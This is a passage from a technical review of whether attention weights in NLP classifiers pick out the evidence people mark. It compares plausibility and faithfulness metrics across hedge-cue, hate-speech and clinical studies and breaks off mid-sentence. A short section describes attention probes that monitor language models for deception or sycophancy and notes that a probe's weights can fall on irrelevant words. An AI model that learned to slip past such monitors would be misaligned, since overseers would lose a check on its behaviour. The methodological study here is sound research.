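If someone picks tokens at random, the expected overlap score is the length of the span divided by the length of the text, however many tokens they pick. For a two-token expression, the chance level is 2/104, or about 0.02, in an average SHERLOCK email and 0.20 in the ten-token example. A score of 0.50 is 26 times the chance level in the average email and 2.5 times the chance level in the ten-token example.

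In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019) used a model that takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows. They selected the tokens whose attention weights exceeded a threshold and compared them with the words people had highlighted. Precision was 46.7 percent for the hypothesis and 20.0 percent for the premise. Selecting every token would have given 35.2 and 18.5 percent, so the attention weights barely improved precision on the premise.

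The attention weights look even worse when measured by token F1. Selecting every token gives a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 52 percent for the hypothesis and 31 percent for the premise, while the thresholded attention weights reached 39.9 and 19.6 percent. Training with a loss that favored concentrated attention raised the F1 for the hypothesis to 57.8 percent, less than six points above selecting every token.

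For SHERLOCK, random tokens are too easy a baseline to beat. An email contains about three candidate dates, and a model could learn to attend to all of them whichever one it is judging. If it spread its attention evenly over three two-word dates, the overlap score would be 2/6, or 0.33. That is 17 times the chance level, even though the weights would not show which date the model was judging. A better baseline would take the attention distribution for "tomorrow" and measure how much of it falls on "next month". If the distribution for "next month" puts no more weight there, the model is attending to dates in general.

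Attention mass also needs to be compared with text length. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), which studies models that assign codes to clinical notes, divides a span's share of the attention by its share of the tokens and calls the result lift. A lift of 1 means that the span gets attention in proportion to its length. The spread weights have a lift of 2.3 and the sharp weights 3.9. But the highest possible lift depends on how much of the text the span covers. It is 5 for two tokens out of ten and 52 for two out of 104, so the paper uses lift only to compare models on the same collection of notes.

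Attention mass on the relevant text can fall drastically in very long inputs. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) found that one attention head's mass on the correct document fell from 0.82 to 0.0018 as the input grew from 500 to 10,000 documents. Dilution explains part of this, since twenty times as many competing documents would have lowered the mass to about 0.19 if the distribution of scores had stayed the same. The rest came from changes in the scores, including a drop in the correct document's highest score from 25.3 to 13.9. Six other heads in the same layer gave the correct document only an equal share of attention at every input size, so averaging all seven heads would have hidden most of the decline.

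A regression can also control for the length of a span. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) gave ten language models questions in which a speaker states a false claim and then asks about having stated it. For each question, the researchers summed the attention weights on the claim's tokens and averaged the sum over all heads and layers. In a regression that controlled for the number of tokens in the claim, the claim received more attention on questions the models got wrong than on those they got right. This held in all ten models and was statistically significant in nine, so more attention on the relevant span is not in itself an improvement.

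### The histogram in the appendix

Patra and colleagues plot a histogram of overlap scores for each version of SHERLOCK and include the Baskerville email as an illustration. In the histogram, the version with the tagging loss concentrates its attention much better around the expression. They call the plotted quantity "coverage", which suggests recall, but their formula computes precision.

They report no average score and, as with F1, no repeated training runs. Networks trained from different random starting values can end up with different attention weights even if their losses are the same, so part of the difference may be unrelated to the tagging loss.

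The direction of the effect is still believable, because random clustering error would blur both histograms and is unlikely to consistently favor one. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the overlap score can jump from near 0 to 1 when attention becomes only slightly more concentrated. Clustering can mistakenly keep the low-weight group only when attention is diffuse, so this error may also affect the two versions unequally. Measuring attention mass for the same expressions across several training runs would settle both questions.

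### Deciding words outside the span

Even a perfect measurement would leave a larger problem, because the words that make "next month" irrelevant, "I plan on taking up Mr Baskerville's case", lie outside the span. Suppose SHERLOCK attended to them directly, with weights of 0.36 on "I" and 0.40 on "plan" in the ten-token example and at most 0.05 on any other token. The kept group would be "I plan", and the overlap score would be 0, the worst possible, even though the model had attended to the evidence.

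The measures borrowed from image research make more sense in their original setting. *CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-generated scenes and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The answer depends only on the sphere, so relevance inside its outline at least falls on the evidence. In SHERLOCK, the span is the thing being judged, and most of the evidence about it is elsewhere.

A better span would help only partly. Annotators could mark "I plan on taking up" as the reason for discarding the date, as they do for the texts in *ERASER*, but high overlap with those words would still only show that the attention weights are plausible. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) makes the same point about localisation measures for images, which are computed without regard to what the model depends on.

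*ERASER*'s results on film reviews show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. The benchmark scored words by attention weight, by gradient, and with LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The second column below gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the words people had marked. The third gives the average fall in the predicted class's probability when growing portions of the highest-scoring words are deleted.

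| Word scores | Agreement with marked words | Fall in probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Of the three methods, attention weights agree best with people, but deleting the words that attention ranks highest changes the prediction least. Deleting LIME's top-ranked words changes it most, though LIME barely beats random scores on agreement with people. LIME has an advantage on the deletion test because it works by deleting words itself, but the gradient also does better than attention without that advantage.

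*ERASER* reports an even starker contrast on articles about clinical trials, but the contrast is probably an artefact. Attention scored 0.506 for agreement, against 0.014 for random scores, and deleting the most attended words had no effect. If the benchmark joined the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines, a model that gave every word the same weight would score about (1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507. The attention weights may therefore have been flat, which would also explain why deletion had no effect.

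*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) found that words that mislead a large language model attract more attention than other words, but that attention alone does not identify them. The paper used leave-one-out tests to find words that distorted a model's predictions. On five benchmarks, these words received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, while other words received at most 0.75 times the average. Suppressing the most attended words without the leave-one-out test worked poorly, because many words with high attention weights did no harm.

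A direct test of SHERLOCK would keep "next month" and change the words outside the span, for example to "Next month, let's discuss Mr Baskerville's case", where the date is a proposed meeting time. If the relevance score stayed low, the original words "I plan on taking up" could not have been the reason the model discarded the date, whatever the overlap score was.

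## Sentence classifiers whose attention is scored as word labels

In SHERLOCK's emails, the marked span is the date that the model is judging, and most of the evidence about that date lies outside it. In some other tasks, the marked words are themselves the evidence. For example, a sentence in a scientific paper counts as uncertain if it contains a hedge cue, a word such as "may" or "seems", so a classifier can detect uncertain sentences by attending to these cues.

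Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, turned such tasks into a test of attention. They trained a classifier on sentence labels but no word labels (hence "zero-shot"), used its attention weights to label each word, and scored those labels against the words that annotators had marked. This method gives a score for a whole test set, while earlier researchers had mostly looked at the weights on a few example sentences.

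### A sigmoid in place of the softmax

The classifier is a bidirectional recurrent network with one attention distribution over its hidden states. The task has no question or date expression to use as a query, so a small layer computes each word's score $e_i$ from that word's hidden state alone. The classifier then converts the scores into weights in an unusual way.

The softmax uses an exponential, which tends to push most of the weight onto one word. Rei and Søgaard consider this suitable for translation, where a word often corresponds to a single word in the other language. But a sentence can contain three hedge cues or none, and softmax weights sum to 1 in either case. They therefore replaced the exponential with the logistic function, also called the sigmoid:

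$$\tilde\alpha_i = \sigma(e_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{\sum_k \tilde\alpha_k}.$$

Here $\tilde\alpha_i$ is a token score between 0 and 1, and $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight that goes into the context vector. The token scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, so they can all be high or all be low. Rei and Søgaard label a word as a cue if its token score is above the midpoint of 0.5, a natural threshold that requires no clustering or tuning.

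The normalisation hides the overall level of the token scores, however. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 for a two-word text give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and so do scores of 0.09 and 0.03, although the first pair marks one word as a cue and the second marks none. The sentence prediction depends only on the attention weights, so the main loss cannot tell the two pairs apart. Rei and Søgaard fix the level with two extra losses, where $y^{(j)}$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is uncertain and 0 otherwise:

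$$L_2 = \sum_j \Big(\min_i \tilde\alpha_i^{(j)}\Big)^2, \qquad L_3 = \sum_j \Big(\max_i \tilde\alpha_i^{(j)} - y^{(j)}\Big)^2.$$

Training minimises $L_1 + \gamma(L_2 + L_3)$, where $L_1$ is the squared error of the sentence prediction and $\gamma = 0.01$. The term $L_2$ pulls the lowest token score in every sentence towards 0, because not every word can be a cue. The term $L_3$ pulls the highest score towards the sentence's label, because cues occur only in uncertain sentences.

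Rei and Søgaard note that these losses give the model no additional information. But the losses are based on assumptions about how annotators label words, so the test evaluates attention that training has already pushed to look more like word labels.

### Hedge cues, errors and tweets

For comparison, Rei and Søgaard measured the length of the gradient at each word in the same network and marked words whose gradient length stood out by more than 1.5 standard deviations within the sentence. They also trained an ordinary tagger on the word labels as an upper bound. The table gives token F1, averaged over five training runs.

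| Words to find | Attention | Gradient, same network | Supervised tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge cues in scientific text | 73.26 | 16.18 | 79.08 |
| Errors in learners' essays | 28.27 | 21.65 | 34.76 |
| Negative phrases in tweets | 19.23 | 16.90 | 37.02 |
| Positive phrases in tweets | 30.45 | 27.92 | 42.24 |

On hedge cues, attention reaches 93 percent of the supervised score without training on word labels. It also beats the gradient method, but much of that gap comes from the threshold for marking words. The gradient method found 71 percent of the cues but marked about ten wrong words for every right one. It marks words that stand out within their own sentence, so it can mark words in sentences that have no cue. Only about 19 percent of sentences in one collection of biomedical papers contain a cue.

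Mean average precision (MAP) needs no threshold because it measures how highly each method ranks the marked words. Attention scores 87.86 and gradients 80.38. Counting how often words and short phrases occur in uncertain sentences scores 81.78 without a neural network, so a list of typical hedging words can do well on this task.

Grammatical errors are harder to find, and token F1 overstates how well attention finds them. About 15 percent of the words in the test essays are errors, so marking every word would give an F1 of about 26, only two points below the attention's 28.27. Attention is still better than chance, since 28 percent of the words it marks are errors, nearly twice the base rate.

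### Accurate classifiers with uninformative weights

The method broke down when Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, moved it to RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. They put the same sigmoid attention layer on top of RoBERTa's last hidden states and trained the whole network on sentence labels. These are their results for hedge cues:

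| Model and source of the word labels | Sentence F1 | Token F1 | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, sigmoid attention | 84.16 | 72.42 | 87.82 |
| RoBERTa, sigmoid attention | 86.25 | 8.45 | 20.04 |
| RoBERTa, squared sigmoid attention | 87.20 | 67.28 | 91.18 |
| RoBERTa, best single attention head | 86.66 | 25.64 | 79.82 |
| RoBERTa, LIME | 86.66 | 57.14 | 78.44 |
| Random scores | – | 1.63 | 14.15 |

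With RoBERTa, the sentence predictions became slightly more accurate, while token F1 fell from 72.42 to 8.45. One test sentence includes the words "may not be correct, as there seems to be further complexity". Every word in it, including "may" and "cytokines", got a token score of 0.99, and the final full stop got 0.00. In a sentence without hedge cues, every token score was 0.00.

Bujel and colleagues explain that a transformer's own many attention layers spread information about the sentence over all its tokens before the attention layer on top. By then, the hidden state at "cytokines" can also show that the sentence is uncertain. The two extra losses don't prevent this, because each acts on only one token per sentence. In the example, the full stop supplies the low score and any other word supplies the high one, so both losses are close to zero.

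The token scores had in effect become copies of the sentence label. If 19 percent of sentences are uncertain and 0.83 percent of all words are cues, marking every word of every uncertain sentence, and nothing else, would give a precision of about 4 percent. The token F1 would be about 8.2, almost exactly what the RoBERTa model scored.

Bujel and colleagues repaired the method by raising the token scores to a power $\beta$ before normalising them:

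$$\alpha_i = \frac{\tilde\alpha_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_k \tilde\alpha_k^{\,\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, token scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give weights in the ratio 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Squaring has to work during training, by amplifying small differences between scores, because it cannot separate words whose scores are already equal. In the example sentence, "may" and "seems" still got 0.99, while most other words dropped to between 0.01 and 0.21. The exception was "not", which got 0.94 although the annotators had not marked it. Token F1 recovered to 67.28, which is still below the recurrent network's score, although the ranking of words is better.

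The repaired method is not quite zero-shot, because choosing its exponent required word labels. Bujel and colleagues tried exponents from 1 to 4 and picked 2 because it improved word labelling on development data.

Squaring also did little to make the attention selective on learners' essays. Token F1 was 33.31, close to the 34.76 of Rei and Søgaard's supervised tagger. But the tagger marks few words, about half of them correctly, while the squared attention finds 85 percent of the errors with 21 percent precision, which means it marks more than 60 percent of all words.

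*Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (Bujel, Caines and colleagues, 2023) applied the squared version to whole film reviews using Longformer, a transformer for long texts. With these longer texts, most token scores were again close to 1. The model classified positive and negative reviews with an F1 of 93.41, but its token F1 on the passages that people had marked in positive reviews was 6.89, compared with 5.46 for random labels, and its MAP was below the random level. The researchers suspected that the extra losses reached too few words, and they found that only about 5 percent of tokens received any direct training signal from those losses.

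They first changed the loss to cover every token, pushing a fixed share of the highest scores towards the document's label and all the others towards 0. This raised token F1 to 14.13. They then ran RoBERTa on each sentence separately and combined the sentences only in the final attention layer, so a word's hidden state couldn't contain information from other sentences. This raised token F1 to 25.46, the highest of the versions they tested, but document F1 fell to 91.85, the lowest.

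Accuracy on the main task therefore does not measure localisation. On hedge cues, a model whose attention finds most of the cues and one whose attention is flat differ by less than one point of sentence F1. SHERLOCK's extra point of F1 from the tagging loss is no evidence that its attention became more concentrated.

### Entities and medication instructions

The same approach can extract information when nobody has labelled the individual words. *Weakly Supervised Attention Networks for Entity Recognition* (Patra and Moniz, 2019) trained a network on labels that record only whether each kind of entity is present in a text, then used its attention to locate the entities. Patra and Moniz describe the results as reasonably good for a model with no word labels. Patra later led the work on SHERLOCK, which has labels for individual words.

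It matters whether sentence labels record each kind of entity separately. Pîslar and Rei (2020), in *Seeing Both the Forest and the Trees*, gave each word label its own attention head, for example one for people and one for places. Their sentence labels for news text recorded only whether a sentence contained any named entity, so the labels didn't distinguish the head for people from the head for places. Without auxiliary losses, the model beat random labelling only on the news text, where its precision was 13.18 percent, against 13.09 for random labels. With auxiliary losses, including one like Rei and Søgaard's, it beat random labelling on all three of their datasets. On learners' errors, divided into five types, it scored only 5.64 on a version of F1 that favours precision, against 4.50 for random labels. They also added a language modelling loss and a term that pushes the heads apart,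 so the improvement can't be attributed to the attention loss alone.

*Weakly Supervised Medication Regimen Extraction from Medical Conversations* (Patel, Konam and Selvaraj, 2020) is a closer parallel to SHERLOCK. In conversations between doctors and patients, it uses the name of a medicine as the query, much as SHERLOCK uses a date expression. The model predicts how often the patient should take the medicine, in what form, and whether the doctor is changing the prescription. In one conversation the label for Fosamax is "twice a week", and the matching span is "one pill on Monday and one on Thursday". Annotators had to mark enough words for someone to work out the label from the span alone, so the span is evidence for the label, unlike the date in SHERLOCK.

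Patel and colleagues argue that attention weights are reliable only if everything the classifier uses has to pass through them, which they call an attention bottleneck. They encoded the conversation with a frozen BERT. When they fine-tuned BERT instead, information spread to neighbouring tokens and the extracted spans got worse, as expected from the RoBERTa results.

Information from other words can still get through the bottleneck in two ways. First, BERT's hidden states already mix information from different words before this training starts, as Brunner and colleagues measured. Second, in the version that localises best without span labels, a small transformer reads the whole conversation to compute the attention scores, so its choice of token could in principle encode the answer, whatever that token means.

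That small transformer also improved localisation but lowered classification accuracy. It replaced the additive score because most conversations mention several medicines, and the additive score often attended to instructions for the wrong one. Average token F1 rose from 40.10 to 47.70, while classification F1 fell from 52.40 to 47.58. An ordinary BERT classifier without the bottleneck reached 58.48. In a sample of 800 examples, 15 to 36 percent of the training labels, depending on the attribute, relied on information outside the excerpt, so no span could have justified them.

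The softmax found the right region but also gave very low weights to some words inside a phrase, which broke the span into pieces. Patel and colleagues also tried replacing it with fusedmax, which encourages neighbouring words to have equal weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. Fusedmax gave unbroken spans but picked the wrong region more often. Token F1 fell from 47.70 to 40.82, while a measure based on the longest unbroken match rose from 43.77 to 45.82.

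### Recent tests and attention probes

Training on more texts with whole-text labels can improve localisation. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) measured how many of the most attended words in clinical reports people had marked as reasons for the label. Training on additional labelled reports, without extra marked words, gave high overlap for attention over words but only medium for attention over phrases. The overlap also depended on the percentile used to define "most attended".

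*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) applies the same test to a large language model, using quotations in place of attention. The model was fine-tuned only on verdicts, such as whether a text supports or contradicts a claim, and was then asked to quote its evidence. The F1 between its quotations and the spans people had marked rose from 0.493 to 0.564. The paper attributes the gain to training on the verdicts, so accuracy and localisation can improve together, though neither guarantees the other.

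Sentence classifiers with an attention layer on top are also back in use, as attention probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input, for example to detect deception or flattery. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a formula that, with a single head, amounts to

$$f = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(v \cdot y_j),$$

where $y_j$ is a transformed hidden state, the weights $\alpha_j$ are the softmax of the scores $q \cdot y_j$, and training sets $q$ and $v$. This is the "weight times evidence" form used earlier to analyse SHERLOCK.

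*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows such a probe's weights for a single example of sycophancy, averaged over three training runs. Rei and Søgaard wanted to replace this kind of inspection with a score. The RoBERTa results are a reason for caution, because a language model's hidden states also mix information from many tokens. A probe can detect sycophancy accurately even when its largest weights fall on words that have little to do with sycophancy.

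### Agreement with people

All these scores measure plausibility, because they compare attention weights, or quotations, with words that people marked. Computing them doesn't require changing the input. Bujel and colleagues say that their methods measure plausibility and leave faithfulness open. Two recent sets of metrics, in *EvalxNLP* (2025) and in Muscato and colleagues' work on hate speech, also list token F1 under plausibility.

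In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) prefers to judge explanations by plausibility, meaning agreement with people, partly because deleting words creates unnatural inputs and partly because a network can compensate for a missing word. Both problems are real, but agreement with people doesn't solve them, and Mihaila's own experiment shows why. It scores BERT's last-layer attention, averaged over heads, against the words that people marked in three tasks. It then trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict the marked words from the attention of the separate heads. For each task, ExpNet is trained on the marked words from the other two.

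| Token F1 | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.258 | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Averaged attention | 0.327 | 0.362 | 0.353 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.473 | 0.468 |

ExpNet matches people's word labels more closely on every task, but BERT is frozen, so its predictions depend on the same words in both rows. The improvement shows that the heads contain information about which words people would mark, but it can't show that BERT's predictions depend on those words.

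The low score for attention on ungrammatical sentences is probably due more to the scoring method than to attention itself. Eleven other explanation methods also scored below random on these sentences, all between 0.323 and 0.356. Mihaila selected the 15 highest-scoring tokens in each sentence, and many sentences in that dataset have fewer than 15 tokens.

Scoring attention against word labels can also penalize it for weighting a word that the model may well use. Rei and Søgaard's detector of positive tweets gave a high weight to "disappointing", which counts as an error because the annotators had not marked the word as positive. But a negative word is good evidence that a tweet is not positive, and Rei and Søgaard suggest that the model had learned to use it this way.

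Low agreement is equally hard to interpret. Bujel and colleagues' results for LIME, which masks words and measures how the output changes, come from a RoBERTa classifier without the extra attention layer. LIME's top-scoring words matched the hedge cues with a token F1 of 57.14, so that classifier's output depends on many of the cues. In the example sentence, LIME gave 0.54 to "may" but only 0.12 to "seems", perhaps because either cue is enough when the other is masked. If the RoBERTa model with flat attention depends on the cues in the same way, its token scores of 0.99 don't show it. This could be tested by masking both "may" and "seems" and checking whether that model still classifies the sentence as uncertain.

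## Losses applied directly to the attention weights

SHERLOCK's tagging loss can change the attention weights only indirectly, through the hidden states. Other researchers apply a loss directly to the weights, so that training moves them towards words chosen in advance. This is expected to improve localisation, because the loss targets nearly the same quantity that the localisation measures use. The evidence on whether the model's predictions also come to depend more on the chosen words is much weaker.

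### Targets built from entities

In a task called LAMBADA, a model reads a passage from a novel and guesses its last word. People can easily guess the word when they have several sentences of context, but can't when they see only the last sentence. In one example, Tony wants Jon to leave, and Jon tries to cut short a conversation, so the missing name of the person he is talking to must be "Tony". Knowing which names and pronouns refer to the same person helps with the task.

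Cheng and Erk (2020), in *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding*, used existing software to find these coreferent mentions, then trained an attention head to connect them. Let $S_{ij}$ be 1 if tokens $i$ and $j$ are mentions of the same entity and 0 otherwise, and let $A_{ij}$ be the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{coref}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_i n_i \log\Big(\sum_j A_{ij} S_{ij}\Big), \qquad n_i = \sum_j S_{ij},$$

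where $k$ is the number of tokens with at least one target and the outer sum covers only those tokens. The sum inside the logarithm is the attention mass on the targets, so the loss is zero when they receive all of it. The loss doesn't depend on how the mass is divided among several targets.

Average accuracy over four training runs rose from 60.54 to 61.51 percent. With ELMo's word representations, it rose from 61.38 to 63.71 percent, just above the 63.24 percent of GPT-2, which has hundreds of times as many trainable parameters. The gains came mostly where coreference should help. On development passages whose missing word was a pronoun, accuracy rose by 4.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for nouns.

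However, some of the benefit may have little to do with entities. When Cheng and Erk instead trained a head to attend from each word to the word it depends on grammatically, accuracy without ELMo was 61.06 percent, a gain about half as large as the one from coreference. The loss also changes the layers below the supervised head, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses that head's weights to find its answer. A control with random targets would help separate these effects.

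### Rewarding attention near a mention

A target can also be a neighbourhood. *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (2019) presents a system for questions such as how many yards a player's shortest field goal was. One of its steps attends from each token in the passage to the numbers in the passage, to find the number that belongs with "field goal". Early versions often attended to numbers far away. The developers therefore added a window loss:

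$$H = -\sum_i \log\Big(\sum_{j:\,|n_j - i| \le 10} A_{ij}\Big),$$

where $n_j$ is the position of number $j$. This is again the negative logarithm of an attention mass, but it needs no annotation, only the assumption that a number usually stands within ten tokens of the thing it describes. With the window losses for numbers, dates and other arguments, F1 rose from 57.3 to 73.1. A version built on BERT failed to train at all without them.

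Saha, Joty and Hoi (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning*, adapted this loss for a system that learns only from final answers. They added a term meant to keep the attention outside the window evenly spread. For one token, with attention mass $M$ inside the window, the loss is

$$-\log M + \sum_{j\ \text{outside}} A_{ij}\log A_{ij}.$$

As a side effect, the added term falls as attention leaves the window, at least at first, which counteracts the original window loss. The original loss is lowest when no attention is outside the window. With ten numbers outside the window, the printed formula is lowest when about half of the attention is outside.

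Saha and colleagues' system correctly answered 50.97 percent of questions with numerical answers, compared with 42.30 percent for GenBERT, a language model without separate reasoning steps. The two systems differ in almost every way, so we can't tell from this comparison what the loss contributed. The large gain in the 2019 system is better evidence that a window loss can help, but it is also a measure of accuracy rather than of dependence on particular words.

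### Hate speech and the words annotators marked

For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, annotators also marked the words that justified the label. These rationales cover about 5.5 tokens on average, while the average post has 23.4.

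To turn the rationales into a target for attention, Mathew and colleagues gave each token the share $r_i$ of annotators who had marked it, then applied a softmax with a temperature $\tau$:

$$g_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(r_k/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = -\sum_i g_i \log \alpha_i.$$

A lower temperature concentrates more of the target on the marked words. If everyone marked the same 5 words in a 23-word post, those words would get 43 percent of the target at a temperature of 1 and 98 percent at 0.2. This cross-entropy loss is also stricter than the coreference loss because it depends on how attention is divided among the target words. If the target is "next month", with half the target weight on each word, attention weights of 0.80 and 0.04 have the same total as 0.42 and 0.42, but the cross-entropy is 1.72 for the uneven pair and 0.87 for the even one.

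Normal posts have no rationale, so their target gives every word equal weight. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), a later paper on the same posts, describes the same construction. To match both kinds of target, a model has to make its attention sharp on toxic posts and flat on normal ones. It must therefore largely distinguish the two kinds of post before it computes the weights, and sharp attention may result from the model's decision rather than contribute to it.

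### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Mathew and colleagues took two measures of faithfulness from *ERASER*. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for text $x$, and let $r$ be the words an explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's prediction falls without the selected words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls with only those words, so lower is better. A negative sufficiency means the model is more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text.

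If an annotator marks "idiots" in the sentence "These idiots ruin every match" and a classifier's largest attention weight falls on the same word, the explanation is as plausible as it can be. The table gives the two faithfulness scores for four invented classifiers, each assigning a probability of 0.88 to "offensive" when its condition holds and 0.12 when it doesn't.

| The classifier needs | Without "idiots" | Only "idiots" | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
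|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiots" | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| "ruin" | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| both words | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| either word | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the classifier that needs "idiots" alone gets good scores on both measures. In the last row, "ruin" hides the effect of deleting "idiots", the same problem that repeated words cause for leave-one-out. Agreement with the annotator is perfect in every row, so it can't distinguish the four classifiers.

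### Plausibility and faithfulness after supervision

Mathew and colleagues trained a bidirectional recurrent network and BERT with and without the attention loss. In BERT, they applied the loss to the last layer's attention from a special token at the start of the text, whose final hidden state feeds the classifier. They selected the five highest-scoring tokens in each post. The last column below uses five tokens chosen by LIME, the deletion-based method, on the same classifier.

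| Classifier | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, no attention loss | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 | 0.308 |
| Recurrent, attention loss | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 | 0.343 |
| BERT, no attention loss | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 | 0.436 |
| BERT, attention loss | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.500 |

In the recurrent network, attention becomes much more plausible but no more faithful. Token F1 against the annotators' words rises by 0.137, but the words attention selects matter no more to the prediction, as comprehensiveness barely changes and sufficiency gets slightly worse.

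BERT's attention gets worse on all three measures, including agreement with the words it was trained to match. Mathew and colleagues don't explain this. They chose the weight of the attention loss, 100, for its effect on classification, which improved slightly in both networks. Macro F1, the F1 score averaged over the three classes, rose from 0.614 to 0.629 in the recurrent network and from 0.674 to 0.687 in BERT.

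Comparing comprehensiveness between two separately trained classifiers is risky, because one may react more strongly to any deletion. The LIME column allows a comparison within each classifier. Without the attention loss, deleting BERT's five most attended tokens lowers the probability slightly more than deleting LIME's five. With the loss, deleting LIME's tokens lowers it by 0.500, while deleting the most attended ones lowers it by only 0.424. The supervised BERT therefore depends heavily on some small set of words, but its attention weights identify them less well than LIME does. In the recurrent network, the gap between LIME and attention roughly doubles with the loss, from 0.030 to 0.062.

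Mathew and colleagues also varied the weight of the attention loss. Increasing it improved classification, plausibility and sufficiency but lowered comprehensiveness. The gain in sufficiency is hard to reconcile with the table, where both supervised networks have worse sufficiency than their unsupervised counterparts. The fall in comprehensiveness is the clearer warning, because a developer who tuned the weight for accuracy and agreement with people would not notice it.

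### Supervising a single head

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, got far better agreement with annotators by supervising one of BERT's 144 attention heads. Their loss, applied only to hateful and offensive posts, penalised the squared difference between that head's weights and a target based on the words that at least half of the annotators had marked. Token F1 reached 0.651. Span F1, with matches determined by IoU, rose to 0.539, against 0.222 for the best earlier model.

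They describe the resulting explanations as more faithful, but the measurements are mixed. Sufficiency improved to −0.013, from 0.057 for BERT without attention supervision. Comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.417 (standard deviation 0.019 over five runs) against 0.447 for the unsupervised BERT. Even the gain in plausibility depends on the measure. The area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no cut-off, was 0.753, slightly below the unsupervised BERT's 0.778. The supervised head thus separates a few marked words very clearly from the rest but does not rank the marked words better overall.

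Results on Portuguese Instagram posts show a wider gap. With attention supervision, a Portuguese version of BERT had a token F1 of 0.745 and a comprehensiveness of 0.454. LIME explanations of the same kind of network, trained without it, had a lower token F1 of 0.670 but a higher comprehensiveness of 0.909. The figures come from separately trained classifiers, so they don't give the exact size of the difference, but they show that agreement with people (token F1) and dependence (comprehensiveness) don't rise together.

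Another result suggests that the supervised head may not matter much to the prediction. As Eilertsen and colleagues increased the weight of the attention loss from 0 to 100, token F1 rose from 0.122 to 0.678 while classification accuracy stayed nearly constant. If the classifier relied on this head to find its evidence, redirecting most of the head's attention should probably have changed its accuracy. Perhaps the classifier relies mostly on the other 143 heads, or perhaps the hidden states already carry the same evidence at many positions.

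Their examples are hard to read as explanations for the same reason. In a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, the supervised head put 99 percent of its weight on the slur, yet the model correctly predicted that the post was not offensive. The loss never applied to normal posts, so the head may only have learned to find words that annotators tend to mark, regardless of what the model predicts. In "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants", supervision moved the largest weights from "you" and "go" to "all" and "hate". Annotators preferred those words, but most of the hostility is in the first clause. Finding out which part the model uses would require changing the words.

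Supervision also requires a single judgment of which words matter. Muscato and colleagues object that majority voting hides reasonable disagreement about both labels and rationales. In HateXplain, for example, all three annotators chose different labels for 919 posts, which Mathew and colleagues excluded.

### How much a prediction loses without trained weights

A more direct check is to remove the trained weights and measure how much the model's performance drops. *Explainable Slot Type Attentions to Improve Joint Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (Gunaratna, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that labels words in spoken requests, such as "Los Angeles" as the origin of a flight. The model computes separate attention weights for each type of label. An auxiliary loss shapes those weights by training each attention output to predict which words have that label.

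Gunaratna and colleagues then trained a version in which all these weights were equal. The labelling score fell from 97.24 to 96.88 on one dataset and from 96.20 to 95.78 on another. They take the drop as evidence that the weights are important, but the model labels requests almost as well without them. The retrained model could also have learned to get the information elsewhere, so the test can't show how much the original model relied on its weights.

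Two judges also rated whether the attention patterns stayed similar when a request was reworded, and gave them 698 of 720 possible points. Stability is desirable in an explanation, but stable weights can still fall on words that don't drive the prediction.

### A locality penalty as an explanation

Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, makes the strongest claim for losses of this kind. The paper adds a penalty to the training of GPT-2 that discourages attention between different blocks of text, where a block is a run of 2 to 10 tokens with similar embeddings:

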